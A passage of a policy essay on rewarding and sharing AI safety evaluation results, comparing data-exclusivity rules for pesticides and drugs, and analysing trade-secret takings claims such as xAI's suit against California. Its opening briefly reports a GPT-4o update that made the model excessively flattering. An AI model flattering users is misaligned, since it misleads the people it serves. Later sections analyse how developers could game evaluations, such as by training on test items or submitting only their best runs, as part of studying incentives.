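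The developer may also change the model after a business has built a product on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but began withdrawing it three days later. Anyone who relies on a developer's evaluation therefore needs to know exactly which version of the model it covers.

### Sharing tests instead of results

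Developers can also share test questions, methods and threat models (accounts of how a model might contribute to harm). Each developer then tests its own model, so differences between the models do not matter. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they can use forecasts made jointly with other developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

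Laboratories use published methods to test whether a chemical causes cancer, and the valuable part is the result for that chemical. In AI, the situation is nearly reversed. One developer's result may be useless to another, but a set of biology questions that took experts months to write could test dozens of models. Small developers that can't afford to write their own tests probably gain the most from shared tests.

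Publishing a test can make its results unreliable, because the questions and answers end up in the data developers use to train later models. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to 50 of the 200 problems in a public test. It gets those 50 right and about 90 of the other 150, so it scores about 70%. If the test measures dangerous knowledge, the model looks more dangerous than it is. A developer could also make a model look safer than it is by training it on the published requests from a test of how often models refuse harmful requests.

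In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Developers can reduce this kind of memorization by sharing tests privately or by letting one outside evaluator keep the questions and test everyone's models.

### When is a model "similarly safe or safer"?

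The Code lets a developer rely on another model's assessment in one situation. If the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", it can skip some of the Code's requirements. The developer makes this comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. This resembles read-across between similar chemicals under REACH.

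The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the safety chapter appeared in July 2025. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
- The developer that wants to rely on the model has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
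- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Visibility is the hardest condition for a competitor to meet. The Code treats a developer as having enough visibility into its own models, and into any model for which it has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters. Companies closely guard the parameters of their best closed models. A developer without them could still argue that it knows enough about the model, but it would have to allow a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. Most developers will therefore probably use their own earlier models. A competitor's open-weight model is the next most likely choice, although its parameters alone may not reveal enough about how the competitor trained it.

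The developer then has to compare its new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

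A developer that meets these conditions for a particular risk does not have to hire independent evaluators to test for that risk or give outsiders free access to study it after release. It may also not have to publish a summary of its report. If the conditions hold for every major risk it has identified, it can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. For example, if a new model matches the reference model in hacking but is clearly better at biology, its developer needs outside tests for biological risks but not for cyberattacks, and must still provide the updates.

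The developer still has to evaluate its own model and justify the comparison to the AI Office. It can rely on the conclusion that the reference model's risks are acceptable, but it cannot submit another company's results in place of its own. The exemption is therefore much narrower than the permission to cite a competitor's study under FIFRA.

The Code does not require a developer to get permission or pay to use another company's model as a reference. This leads to some free riding. A developer whose model outperforms all others has no suitable reference and must arrange outside evaluations, which may spare its followers the same expense. But the followers save only part of the cost of testing, and few can get the access they need.

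Relying on a reference model can also spread mistakes, since developers may miss any danger that the original assessment missed. When a model loses its status as a safe reference, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or do the work they skipped. That is a long time for a model that may have a successor within a year.

### What do developers and governments share now?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published what they found. Neither relied on the other's results, so the exercise was closer to replication than to data sharing. Earlier that year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

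Some outside evaluators can test models before release. The nonprofit METR has such access at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that evaluators often get only days and can usually do little more than query the model and read its answers. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A second developer would have good reason to hesitate before relying on such a brief test.

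The US government gets access through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway). In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary 30-day review window before release (Jenner & Block, *New AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks used under the order (Ropes & Gray, *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

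Six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

In the EU, developers that follow the Code give the AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to a model's major risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. A competitor that reads only the summary may not learn enough about how the developer ran a test to judge whether the result applies to its own model.

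Companies have several reasons to share less than they could. Jenner & Block advises developers to get legal and technical assurances against further disclosure before giving the government access to a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that detailed outputs can let an evaluator work out a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a full report on a model's safeguards might describe how to get around them, which would help attackers as much as other developers. Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time.

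Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage most of these problems, for example with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and software that lets evaluators examine a model without copying it. Some of that software is still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models. These measures would make it easier for outsiders to test a model, but they would not make the results apply to a different one.

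### Does any law make release depend on evaluation?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Developers do not need a regulator's approval to release a model, though those that follow the Code complete a full assessment first. China's filing system comes closer to a pre-market data requirement. In the United States, the June order rules out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the government now licenses models anyway, without explicit authority from Congress, citing its use of export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the public market. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress, none of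 which was law in early December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, though most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

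As with pesticides, a data right pays only if competitors need the data to enter the market. A right to stop regulators from relying on one developer's results for another's model would be worth very little if the government does not require evaluations, or requires a separate one for each new model. Such a right would matter most for open-weight models, because companies that host or fine-tune them could use the same results. But a developer that gives away its model usually wants other companies to adopt it, so it has little reason to withhold the safety results.

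## What form could a right in AI evaluation results take?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to give AI developers or evaluators exclusive use of their safety results, or a right to payment from competitors that rely on them. The published plans for encouraging safety work would fund or reward it in other ways.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay outside assessors. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would make such a fund compulsory.

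Other plans offer legal protection or tax relief. Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt into certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in May 2026 that gives verified companies some evidentiary support in civil cases. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a 25% tax credit for developers' research on AI security and responsible development. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

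None of these plans lets a company earn anything from a competitor's use of its results. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, borrows FIFRA's arbitration system for AI, but to settle claims over trade secrets that a government discloses.

An economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some reason to think that payment from other users could help. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on making the language model safer because its fees capture only part of what those firms gain. The paper deals with everyday errors such as toxic replies, not catastrophes, and with safety training rather than testing. Still, the same reasoning should apply to a test whose results customers can use, and more strongly to an open-weight model, whose developer may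 collect no fees.

### Four designs

The rules for pesticides, industrial chemicals and drugs suggest four ways to reward an AI evaluation. The periods in the table are rough guesses.

| Design | What triggers it | Reward | Who pays | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short exclusive period | A company files a valid evaluation with a regulator | The regulator may not rely on it to clear another company without permission | Competitors, by buying permission or running their own tests | Three months from the model's release |
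| Payment for reliance | Another company cites the evaluation in its own filing | A share of the cost | Each company that cites it | Two years from filing |
| Shared cost of an ordered test | A regulator orders several companies to test the same model or risk | Contributions to whoever runs the test | Everyone who receives the order, and companies that enter later | Two years from completion |
| Separate benefit | A regulator requests a specific test and the company runs it as asked | Faster review of a later model | Companies that wait longer for their own reviews | One use, within a year |

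The periods are short because developers replace models quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 rate, a lab would make about 74 releases during ten years of exclusive use. *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2026) argues that Congress should adjust exclusivity even for drugs, to reflect how much AI has improved research efficiency.

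**An exclusive period** would probably be worth much less in AI than in pesticides. Repeating a cancer study delays a competitor by years, but repeating an AI evaluation might delay it by only a month or so. The competitor would therefore pay little more for permission than the cost of its own test plus a month's profit. A company could try to extend the period by releasing a slightly altered model, testing it again and claiming another three months. FIFRA limits this kind of extension for pesticides by giving studies for a new use the same end date as the original studies. The developer of an open-weight model may not want exclusivity.

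**Payment for reliance** can last longer because it keeps nobody out of the market, and some companies keep using an open-weight model long after its successor appears. It also gives the tester a reason to exaggerate its costs, for example by billing its own computer time at the price it would charge a customer. Competitors, meanwhile, are tempted to use the result without citing it. FIFRA makes this difficult because EPA can cancel a pesticide seller's registration, but a company that hosts an AI model and doesn't have to file anything can read the results and pay nothing.

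A developer might also test one version of a model and release another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers may have a commercial incentive to do this, and suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. For open-weight models, a hash of the files would be enough.

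**Shared costs** make sense for a risk that many companies have to assess at once. One model's results rarely apply to another, so the regulator could order developers to share the cost of building a test, such as a secret set of biology questions. Each developer would then pay to run the test on its own model. A large company might commission a needlessly expensive test to burden its smaller rivals, so the regulator would need to approve the budget. It would also need to choose a tester if the companies couldn't agree on one, as ECHA does. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run their fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems.

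**A separate benefit** would follow the US programme for drug trials in children, which rewards a company for running trials that FDA requests. The benefit could also be faster review, which has a precedent in drugs. A company that develops certain treatments for tropical or rare childhood diseases can earn a voucher that cuts FDA's target time for reviewing another drug from about ten months to six. The company can also sell the voucher, and AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015.

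Cutting the US government's 30-day review window for AI models to 10 days would let a developer release a model 20 days earlier, which is about 40% of the median time between releases. But the window is voluntary, so developers can already skip it. If review became compulsory, a shorter review would be a valuable reward but a risky one, because a developer could run the requested test on a harmless model and use the shorter review for its most dangerous one. Moving the developer up the queue without shortening the review itself would be safer. A tax credit or protection from lawsuits would avoid this problem, although a tax credit would tempt companies to relabel ordinary engineering as safety research.

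### A $6 million evaluation

Suppose company A spends $6 million to find out whether an open-weight model can help attackers break into computer networks. Five other companies host the same model and rely on A's results. They could split the cost equally or according to how much text each company processes with the model:

| Company | Share of usage | Pays under an equal split | Pays under a split by usage |
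|---|---|---|---|
| A (ran the test) | 20% | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| B | 40% | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| C | 20% | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| D | 10% | $1 million | $600,000 |
| E | 5% | $1 million | $300,000 |
| F | 5% | $1 million | $300,000 |

If everyone pays, A recovers $5 million under the equal split and $4.8 million under the split by usage. The choice of split matters much more to the other companies. F pays $1 million under the equal split, as much as a company with eight times its usage, and might decide not to offer the model.

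Now suppose only two of the five pay. One of the others operates from a country that doesn't enforce the right, another insists it never relied on the test, and the third has gone out of business. Under the equal split, A recovers $2 million and is left with a bill of $4 million. Under the split by usage, A recovers $3.6 million if B and C pay, but only $600,000 if E and F do.

The law could instead divide the whole cost among the companies that do pay. A and two others would then bear $2 million each, so A would recover $4 million. This protects A but doubles the bills of the two honest hosts, which gives them a reason to stop paying too. A rule that hosts cannot operate without paying would work better, but only in countries that license hosts or can otherwise shut them down.

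Usage is also hard to measure. A company that runs the model on its own computers may be the only one that knows how much it uses the model, and it has a reason to report a low figure. An independent accountant could check large hosts' figures without revealing their sales to competitors. For small hosts, the check might cost more than the $300,000 at stake.

### Paying for unwelcome results

So far A has recovered money because others could use its results. If the evaluation finds that the model is good at hacking, some hosts may drop the model and have no reason to cite the test. Others may keep it and add a filter. They would still need A's findings to show what the filter has to block.

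If others pay only after a favourable result, A will run the test only if G + (1 − q)R − C − qL > 0, where q is the probability of an adverse result. Suppose A gains $4 million from testing for its own purposes (G = 4), the test costs $6 million (C = 6), and the five hosts together would pay A $5 million (R = 5). An adverse result would cost A $5 million in lost business (L = 5).

A can choose between two tests, which for simplicity cost the same. The easy one asks the model questions about hacking and has a 5% chance of an adverse result. In the hard one, experts spend weeks giving the model tools and drawing out its abilities, and the chance is 40%. A's expected profit in each case is:

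| When A is paid | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a favourable result | $2.5 million | −$1 million |
| After any valid result | $2.75 million | $1 million |

If A earns the $5 million only after a favourable result, it runs the easy test. If A is paid for any valid result, it no longer loses the reward when the result is adverse, so the hard test becomes worth running. But A would still prefer the easy test, because an adverse result costs it business whether or not the hosts pay. So the regulator would also have to choose the test, as the FDA does for trials in children. If only two hosts paid their equal shares, A would lose money on both tests under either rule.

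Payment regardless of the result also stops being enough if the possible loss, L, is much larger. If L were $10 million, A would lose $1 million on the hard test even with a guaranteed $5 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses a safe harbour, which would reduce penalties for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and fixes it. If a safe harbour cut L to $5 million, the hard test would be worth running again. It would not protect A from losing customers, so its effect depends on how much of the loss comes from legal penalties.

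A duty to test would do more than any of these payments. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A company that must commission an audit can't avoid an unwelcome result by not testing, though it may still prefer a lenient auditor.

This design depends heavily on how "valid" is defined, and many AI evaluations, unlike chemical tests, have no agreed method. A company could run an evaluation ten times and submit the best run. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to have better access partly to prevent such selective disclosure. A company could also make little effort to draw out the model's abilities and collect the same payment as one that tried hard.

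Kalkar and colleagues have a partial solution for evaluations bought by their proposed fund. The evaluator would record its question, the model version and its methods before testing starts, and the fund would pay as the evaluator completed each stage. A well-supported finding that the evidence was insufficient would count as a valid outcome, so a developer could not get a pass by withholding information. The same rules could be used to decide when a company has earned a data right.

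Evaluators could earn more for tests that find problems. Breslav (2023), in informal notes, suggests bounties to encourage competing evaluators to find problems in models before release. Bounties would make hard tests more attractive to outsiders, but would also encourage them to present weak evidence as alarming. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evaluators already have incentives to favour dramatic results. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid both payments that depend on a favourable result and extra payments for finding more failures. That seems right for an evaluation that a regulator will rely on. Bounties are better suited to flaws that anyone can check by reproducing them.

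### Would findings spread more slowly?

If a company discovers that a popular model can help someone make a weapon, other companies need to know within days. A right that made them wait or negotiate for the finding would be dangerous.

A data right need not restrict who can read a result or act on it. Under FIFRA, for example, EPA can use a study as evidence of danger even during the exclusive-use period. An AI law could go further and make prompt disclosure a condition of earning the right, with an exception for details that would help attackers. A company that expects payment when others cite its work also has somewhat less reason to keep the work secret.

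This reply works better for payment than for exclusivity. If a new model has passed its safety tests but other hosts are not allowed to rely on the results for three months, those hosts may keep offering an older, less safe model. That is a good reason to leave out the exclusive period, especially since it would probably earn so little.

Some proposals would encourage sharing without creating a private right. One, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI companies bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophic failures, which would give each company a reason to share its safety tools. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund evaluation infrastructure as a public good, as they do measurement standards. For test questions that every developer could use, public funding looks better than a right to charge, because a fee for each use would discourage small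 developers from testing. The case for a private right is stronger when a test concerns one model and the companies that profit from that model can split the cost of the test.

### Would large developers gain most?

A large developer can afford more tests and more lawyers, so it would probably collect more rewards. Offering faster review as the reward would make the imbalance worse, because faster review is worth more to developers with higher sales. A 20-day head start is worth $40 million to a developer that earns $2 million a day from a new model, but only $200,000 to one that earns $10,000 a day, even if both ran the same test.

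A government could limit this by tying the reward to the cost of the test. For example, it might pay one and a half times the approved cost, regardless of who ran the test. Letting companies sell their review vouchers would also help small developers, but the buyer would often be a large developer with a powerful model, whose review the regulator should least want to rush.

Payments for reliance are less of a problem. Developers of closed models, including some of the largest, would have few competitors to charge because nobody else can host their models. In the $6 million example, B gets the largest bill because it is the biggest host and the split is by usage. The law could also excuse very small hosts such as E and F, which would cost A only $600,000.

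The objection still has some force where a large company runs the test and small hosts help pay for it. Even a fair share of the cost of an expensive test can be more than a start-up can afford, and the large company decides how much to spend on the test unless a regulator or arbitrator limits the bill.

### What would independent evaluators own?

Under FIFRA, the right belongs to the company that submits a study, and the laboratory that ran it gets only its fee. This is reasonable when the company pays the laboratory in full, but some AI evaluators work on different terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks in 2026. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. If the right to payment belonged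 to whoever filed the results, Anthropic could charge other companies for work that METR had largely paid for.

The simplest option is to give the right to whoever paid for the evaluation, and to divide it if several parties paid. Evaluators could also charge for their own test questions and methods. Bucknall and colleagues say evaluators have good reasons to keep these private.

However, ownership could damage an evaluator's independence. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million each time a host cites its results. Hosts would rather cite a result that clears the model, so the evaluator would earn more if popular models passed. A flat fee from a common fund avoids this. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

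Evaluators probably need a right to publish more than a right to be paid by competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

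Owning the results would not have prevented those redactions, because METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. A law could give evaluators more bargaining power by denying the developer any reward for an evaluation unless the evaluator was free to publish the main findings.

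## Could a government share or publish AI evaluation results without paying?

If a developer won't let an evaluator publish its findings, a government could require publication or release results it already holds. In the United States, the developer might then claim that the government had taken its trade secrets and owed it compensation under the Fifth Amendment. No court seems to have ruled on such a claim about an AI evaluation. The claim would probably fail for a headline result, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it would be stronger for details that could help a competitor build a better model or test.

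### Which parts of an evaluation are trade secrets?

Developers publish many headline results when they release a model, and a published result is no longer secret. An unpublished result could qualify for trade secret protection. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability can be a trade secret, if the developer doesn't disclose it and competitors would gain from knowing it. Competitors might learn from an unreleased model's high score which line of research is succeeding.

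Suppose a government publishes test results showing that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals, and the developer loses $50 million in sales. The Supreme Court's footnote about harmful side effects in Monsanto's case suggests that the developer couldn't claim the $50 million as the loss of a trade secret. But if the published report also described a new method for drawing out a model's abilities, and a competitor would have paid $2 million for the method, the developer might have a claim for the $2 million.

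Hattingh notes that trade secret law can protect procedures and methods. He imagines an efficient new test that competitors could reconstruct from its basic premise, so the developer would have to withhold the whole procedure to protect it.

Transcripts can also reveal more than scores do. Musser explains that a competitor can use a model's inputs and outputs to train a smaller model that imitates it. A few sample answers would help little with this, and anyone can already collect answers from a model on the market. The risk is therefore greatest when a government publishes large numbers of transcripts from a model that the developer hasn't released.

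### Takings law since Monsanto

Courts automatically treat some government actions as takings, known as "per se" takings. These include seizing property, physically occupying it and, at least for land, removing all its economic value. For most other regulation, courts weigh the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the same ones used in Monsanto's case. The per se rule is much better for a developer because a good public reason for the disclosure wouldn't defeat its claim.

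According to Musser, a court has only once struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them report the ingredients of their products and let the state publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority had different reasons:

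- Judge Selya thought that publishing a trade secret destroyed it completely and was therefore a taking per se.
- Judge Torruella thought that the rule about total loss of value applied only to land. He found a taking under the Penn Central test because the companies could lose a great deal, had reasonably expected secrecy, and faced a state that had shown only a possible benefit to health.

The companies' expectation rested on a long legal tradition of letting them keep their recipes secret, not on an explicit promise like the one that protected Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. Under this broader approach, an AI developer might not need a promise either. However, a competitor could use a cigarette recipe to make the product, while publishing a finding that a model can help attackers would mostly inform people of a danger. The public benefit of publishing the finding is also easier to show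 than that of publishing a recipe.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakened another of the government's arguments. In Monsanto's case, the Supreme Court had described data submission as a voluntary exchange for the advantages of a registration. *Horne* concerned a federal programme that supported raisin prices by requiring growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% one year and 30% the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. The government relied on the exchange in Monsanto's case and argued that growers who disliked the terms could sell their grapes for other uses.

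Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison. He wrote that the government could regulate raisin sales, but that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit it could grant in exchange for the growers' property. He added: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The Court also held that the per se rule against seizing property without compensation covers movable goods as well as land.

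*Horne* left room for a government to make sellers of hazardous products disclose information about the hazards. A rule requiring developers to publish whether their models can help someone make a weapon fits that description fairly well, but one requiring them to publish the details of how they trained an ordinary chatbot fits less well. A developer could argue that such a chatbot is more like the raisins in *Horne*, which were not hazardous.

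### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

The main test of these arguments in AI concerns training data, not evaluations. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources and sizes, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since the start of 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

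The law doesn't require developers to publish test results. But the information disclosed under it about training data can help outsiders judge whether a model had already seen the test questions, and therefore how far to trust its results.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It then asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets were trade secrets, because competitors could use them to find gaps in their own training data.

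xAI claimed a taking under both tests. Forced publication would destroy its right to keep others from the information, which it called a taking per se. Under the Penn Central test, it said that it had started investing in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and could not have expected such a law. It also complained that California offered no compensation and that the summaries would help competitors far more than consumers. Its other claims were that the law violated its freedom of speech and was too vague.

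Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes, he accepted that xAI faced a real risk of enforcement and could sue, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims:

- **Takings.** xAI had described the industry in general terms and acknowledged that many companies use overlapping datasets. It had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that such details could be trade secrets in theory.
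- **Free speech.** The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, which gets less protection, because the summaries help customers choose between models. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, but not a likelihood.
- **Vagueness.** xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but had used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

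The judge therefore didn't decide whether California would have to pay if its law did expose a trade secret. xAI can still try to prove that it has one. It would have to describe the secret in much more detail, but courts can let a company do this in a sealed filing.

xAI appealed to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the takings claim is part of the appeal. California answered that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.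 In the meantime, the trial court has paused its proceedings and the law remains in force.

Even if xAI proves it has a trade secret, it faces an unfavorable precedent in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). An Oregon law makes drug companies report information about their prices and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. A trial judge held that such publication would be a taking, but the appeals court reversed. It refused to apply the per se rule to trade secrets and held, under the Penn Central test, that drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy in such a heavily regulated industry. Oregon had not published any trade secrets, as the law blog inversecondemnation notes, so a company whose secrets the state did publish might have a better case.

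The drug companies' association has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term, according to Morgan (2026). xAI supports the association and argues in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Supreme Court protected pesticide makers' expectations even though they were heavily regulated too.

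That is only partly right. The Court protected data that Monsanto had submitted under an explicit promise, but it counted the industry's long history of regulation against the company's claim for older data. xAI's argument is stronger for its own industry, because few people would have called generative AI heavily regulated in 2023. If the Supreme Court takes the drug case and rules for the association, laws that make AI developers publish details of their tests will be easier to challenge, whatever happens to AB 2013.

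### Do trade-secret exemptions create a right to secrecy?

How much a developer can reasonably expect to keep secret depends partly on what lawmakers do now. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that xAI should have expected more rules because AI regulation was so new when it made its investments. California already required disclosures about products such as cookware and cleaning supplies, and there was no long tradition of protecting summaries of training data. Hattingh thinks states have an opportunity to set reasonable expectations before companies build their businesses around secrecy.

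xAI can reply that general trade secret law already existed in 2023. But such laws mainly protect companies against theft and breach of confidence. They don't promise that a government will never require disclosure, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Monsanto's oldest data. Hattingh acknowledges that California's position is weaker for models released before the law took effect. A company can leave the California market to avoid future disclosures, but it can't undo sales it has already made.

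Hattingh warned in an earlier article that transparency laws could themselves create an expectation of secrecy. The article covered bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that would make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they test their models. All four bills let developers remove trade secrets from the published version, even if that made the rest incomprehensible, and none gave the state a clear procedure for contesting a removal. If a state later demanded the missing details, a developer could say it had relied on the trade secret exemption.

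California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, or for other reasons such as cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets, according to Hattingh.

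These exemptions probably constrain future lawmakers less than he fears. If California repealed its exemption in 2028, a developer could object to the state publishing passages that the developer had lawfully redacted in 2026, as Monsanto could for data it had submitted under the 1972 promise. Its claim would be weaker for a model it tested after the repeal, because it would know the new terms. Most developers would have replaced their 2026 models by then anyway.

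But testing methods can stay in use longer than models. If a developer still used its 2026 method in 2028, publishing the 2028 test would reveal the method that was secret in 2026. A court that followed *Philip Morris* might also find that, after many years of exemptions, the developer reasonably expected secrecy, even without a promise about the future.

Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk. The attorney general could challenge a redaction after letting the developer respond and suggest another way to disclose the information. Lawmakers could still exempt model parameters completely. Oregon's drug law has a similar public-interest exception, so the Ninth Circuit's decision gives this proposal some support, at least until the Supreme Court decides whether to review it.

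### What should a disclosure law promise?

Musser advises legislators not to promise secrecy when developers must submit information in return for a benefit, such as a licence to operate a model. Legislators should specify clearly in the law what the government may publish and when. Monsanto lost its claim for the data it submitted after September 1978 because the law then had clear terms of this kind.

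He also recommends a procedure for claiming compensation, like arbitration under FIFRA. The Massachusetts tobacco law offered companies no such procedure, and the court struck it down, whereas EPA could go on using Monsanto's data. With a claims procedure, a dispute is more likely to be about how much the government owes than about whether it may publish. A state would have to create its own procedure, because the federal law that let Monsanto sue for compensation covers only claims against the United States.

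Such a procedure need not be expensive. Suppose a secret testing method gives a developer an advantage worth $500,000 a month, and competitors would have worked it out within six months anyway. Publishing it would cost the developer about $3 million, which the government would have to repay. If competitors would have needed three years, the government would owe $18 million. Publishing only the headline result might cause no loss that the government has to repay, so a government should check whether the public needs the method before publishing it.

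Musser adds that a government may sometimes be able to avoid paying. Courts have allowed some uncompensated takings in emergencies and have given states more freedom to protect public health. It is uncertain whether courts would extend either principle to AI, particularly to routine publication that doesn't respond to an immediate danger.

The main objection to relying on a law that promises no secrecy is Monsanto's argument about unconstitutional conditions. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for pesticides, but Musser reports that some scholars still support it, and *Horne* shows that the Court won't accept every condition on selling a product.

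Land-use cases suggest how a court might decide which disclosures a government can require without paying. When a government demands property in return for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to be connected with the harm the building would cause and roughly proportional to it. Courts have not settled whether that test applies to trade secrets. If it did, a requirement to publish findings about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would have a good chance of passing, but a requirement to publish the developer's full training method probably would not.

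The objection is also stronger where developers need no licence, as in the United States, because a general duty to publish would give them little in return beyond permission to keep selling. Hattingh suggests offering a benefit that companies can decline, such as protection from some lawsuits. That makes the exchange more clearly voluntary, but a developer with an especially damaging result could decline the benefit and publish nothing.

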